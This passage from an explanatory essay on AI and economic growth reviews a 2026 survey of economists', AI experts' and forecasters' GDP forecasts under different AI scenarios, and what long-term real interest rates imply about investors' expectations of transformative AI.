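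MacAskill has since moved in the reviewer's direction. He had already told 80,000 Hours in August 2022 that if AI did research, people alive today might see the equivalent of thousands of years of technological progress. In a later interview there, he said he now works on preparing for human-level AI, which he takes seriously as a possibility within about five years. This is not a forecast, but any increase in his probability of AI that can do research should lower his 35 percent estimate.

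### Economists, AI experts and trained forecasters

The most detailed recent survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast average American GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

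Respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, a moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth.

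| Group | To 2030 | To 2030, rapid AI progress | To 2050 | To 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These medians are all far below explosive growth, but none suggests stagnation. Economists expect output per hour to grow by 2 percent a year around 2050 even if AI progress is slow. That is far above Jones's forecast of 0.3 percent, but his forecast is for the very long run, so 2050 is too early to test it. The economists were also optimistic compared with two institutional forecasts of 1.3 and 1.6 percent GDP growth in the late 2040s.

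In their written explanations, economists mostly pointed to slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some feared that rapid progress would reduce growth by putting many people out of work or causing unrest.

Economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario are hard to reconcile with the growth models. In that scenario, machines can do most tasks as cheaply as people by 2030, yet economists expect 55 percent of American adults still to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. That requires very slow adoption, or essential tasks that machines still cannot do. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation reaches growth of almost 10 percent by 2040. Economists' typical range for the five years to 2050 was 1 to 7 percent, but it covers only the middle 80 percent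 of possibilities, so they did not rule out growth that fast.

Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and had published less than those invited, but weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them.

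AI's largest mathematical results came after the survey closed, but they might not have changed the growth forecasts much. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts thought the rapid scenario was more likely than this sample did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues also describe a 2025 Clark Center poll in which most of the leading economists surveyed agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

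### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030. More than 80 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. The results for 2050 were similar.

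This result depends on how little growth economists expect from AI. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7 and 20 percent, a range of 13 points. Their median growth forecast for 2030 is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one, so moving 13 points of probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points. For someone who expects 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same move raises it by almost 4 points. Disagreement about capabilities matters a great deal among people who expect large effects, as it did between MacAskill and his reviewer.

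The scenarios are also broad. One economist may imagine AI that barely surpasses people at most tasks, while another imagines AI that far surpasses them. The calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

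Some people expect powerful AI but not explosive growth. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, expects AI with general human abilities within his lifetime. He thinks explosive growth would require companies and consumers to adapt immediately and data centres to get permits without delay. This is too strict, because by Jones and Tonetti's equation, explosive growth would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks each year, which leaves some room for delay. But Rinehart is right that a model predicting powerful machines does not show that firms would reorganise that quickly.

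### What long-term interest rates imply

Investors also reveal what they expect through the interest rates they accept. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the standard equation, η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer:

real interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth

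The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. If impatience is 1 percent and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1, then growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Fear of extinction also raises the real rate, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

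In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use long-term real interest rates to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. They show that across many countries, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues had concluded from low real rates over 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

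Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5 percent when the post appeared in January 2023, and roughly 2.5 percent during much of 2025. Both rates are far too low for investors who are confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with a substantial chance of it. A bond pays a fixed sum. If explosive growth has made its owner enormously rich by then, or if everyone is dead, that payment is worth almost nothing to the owner. Investors who see a probability p of either outcome within 30 years should therefore value the bond at about 1 − p times its normal price. Its yearly return then rises by −ln(1 − p)/30:

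| Probability of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

On its own, a 1-point rise in rates would correspond to an increase in that probability from zero to about 26 percent. But heavy government borrowing could have raised rates by as much without any change in expectations about AI.

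Critics also doubt the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar might buy something more valuable in the future than it can now, so people would have good reason to save. Others doubt that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend, since they would have to repay the money if they survived.

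Competition for wealth could push interest rates up much further. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over labour income and that the richest households at the time will control most of the AI. In his model, one-year rates rise to 10–16 percent before AI arrives, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect such AI soon, but the result depends on how closely control of AI follows wealth.

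The possibility of stagnation lowers real interest rates, while the possibility of explosive growth raises them. With η at 1, a fall in expected growth from 2 percent to zero lowers the real rate by 2 percentage points. Investors who think stagnation and explosive growth are both likely could therefore accept about the same rate as investors who expect another 30 years of 2 percent growth.
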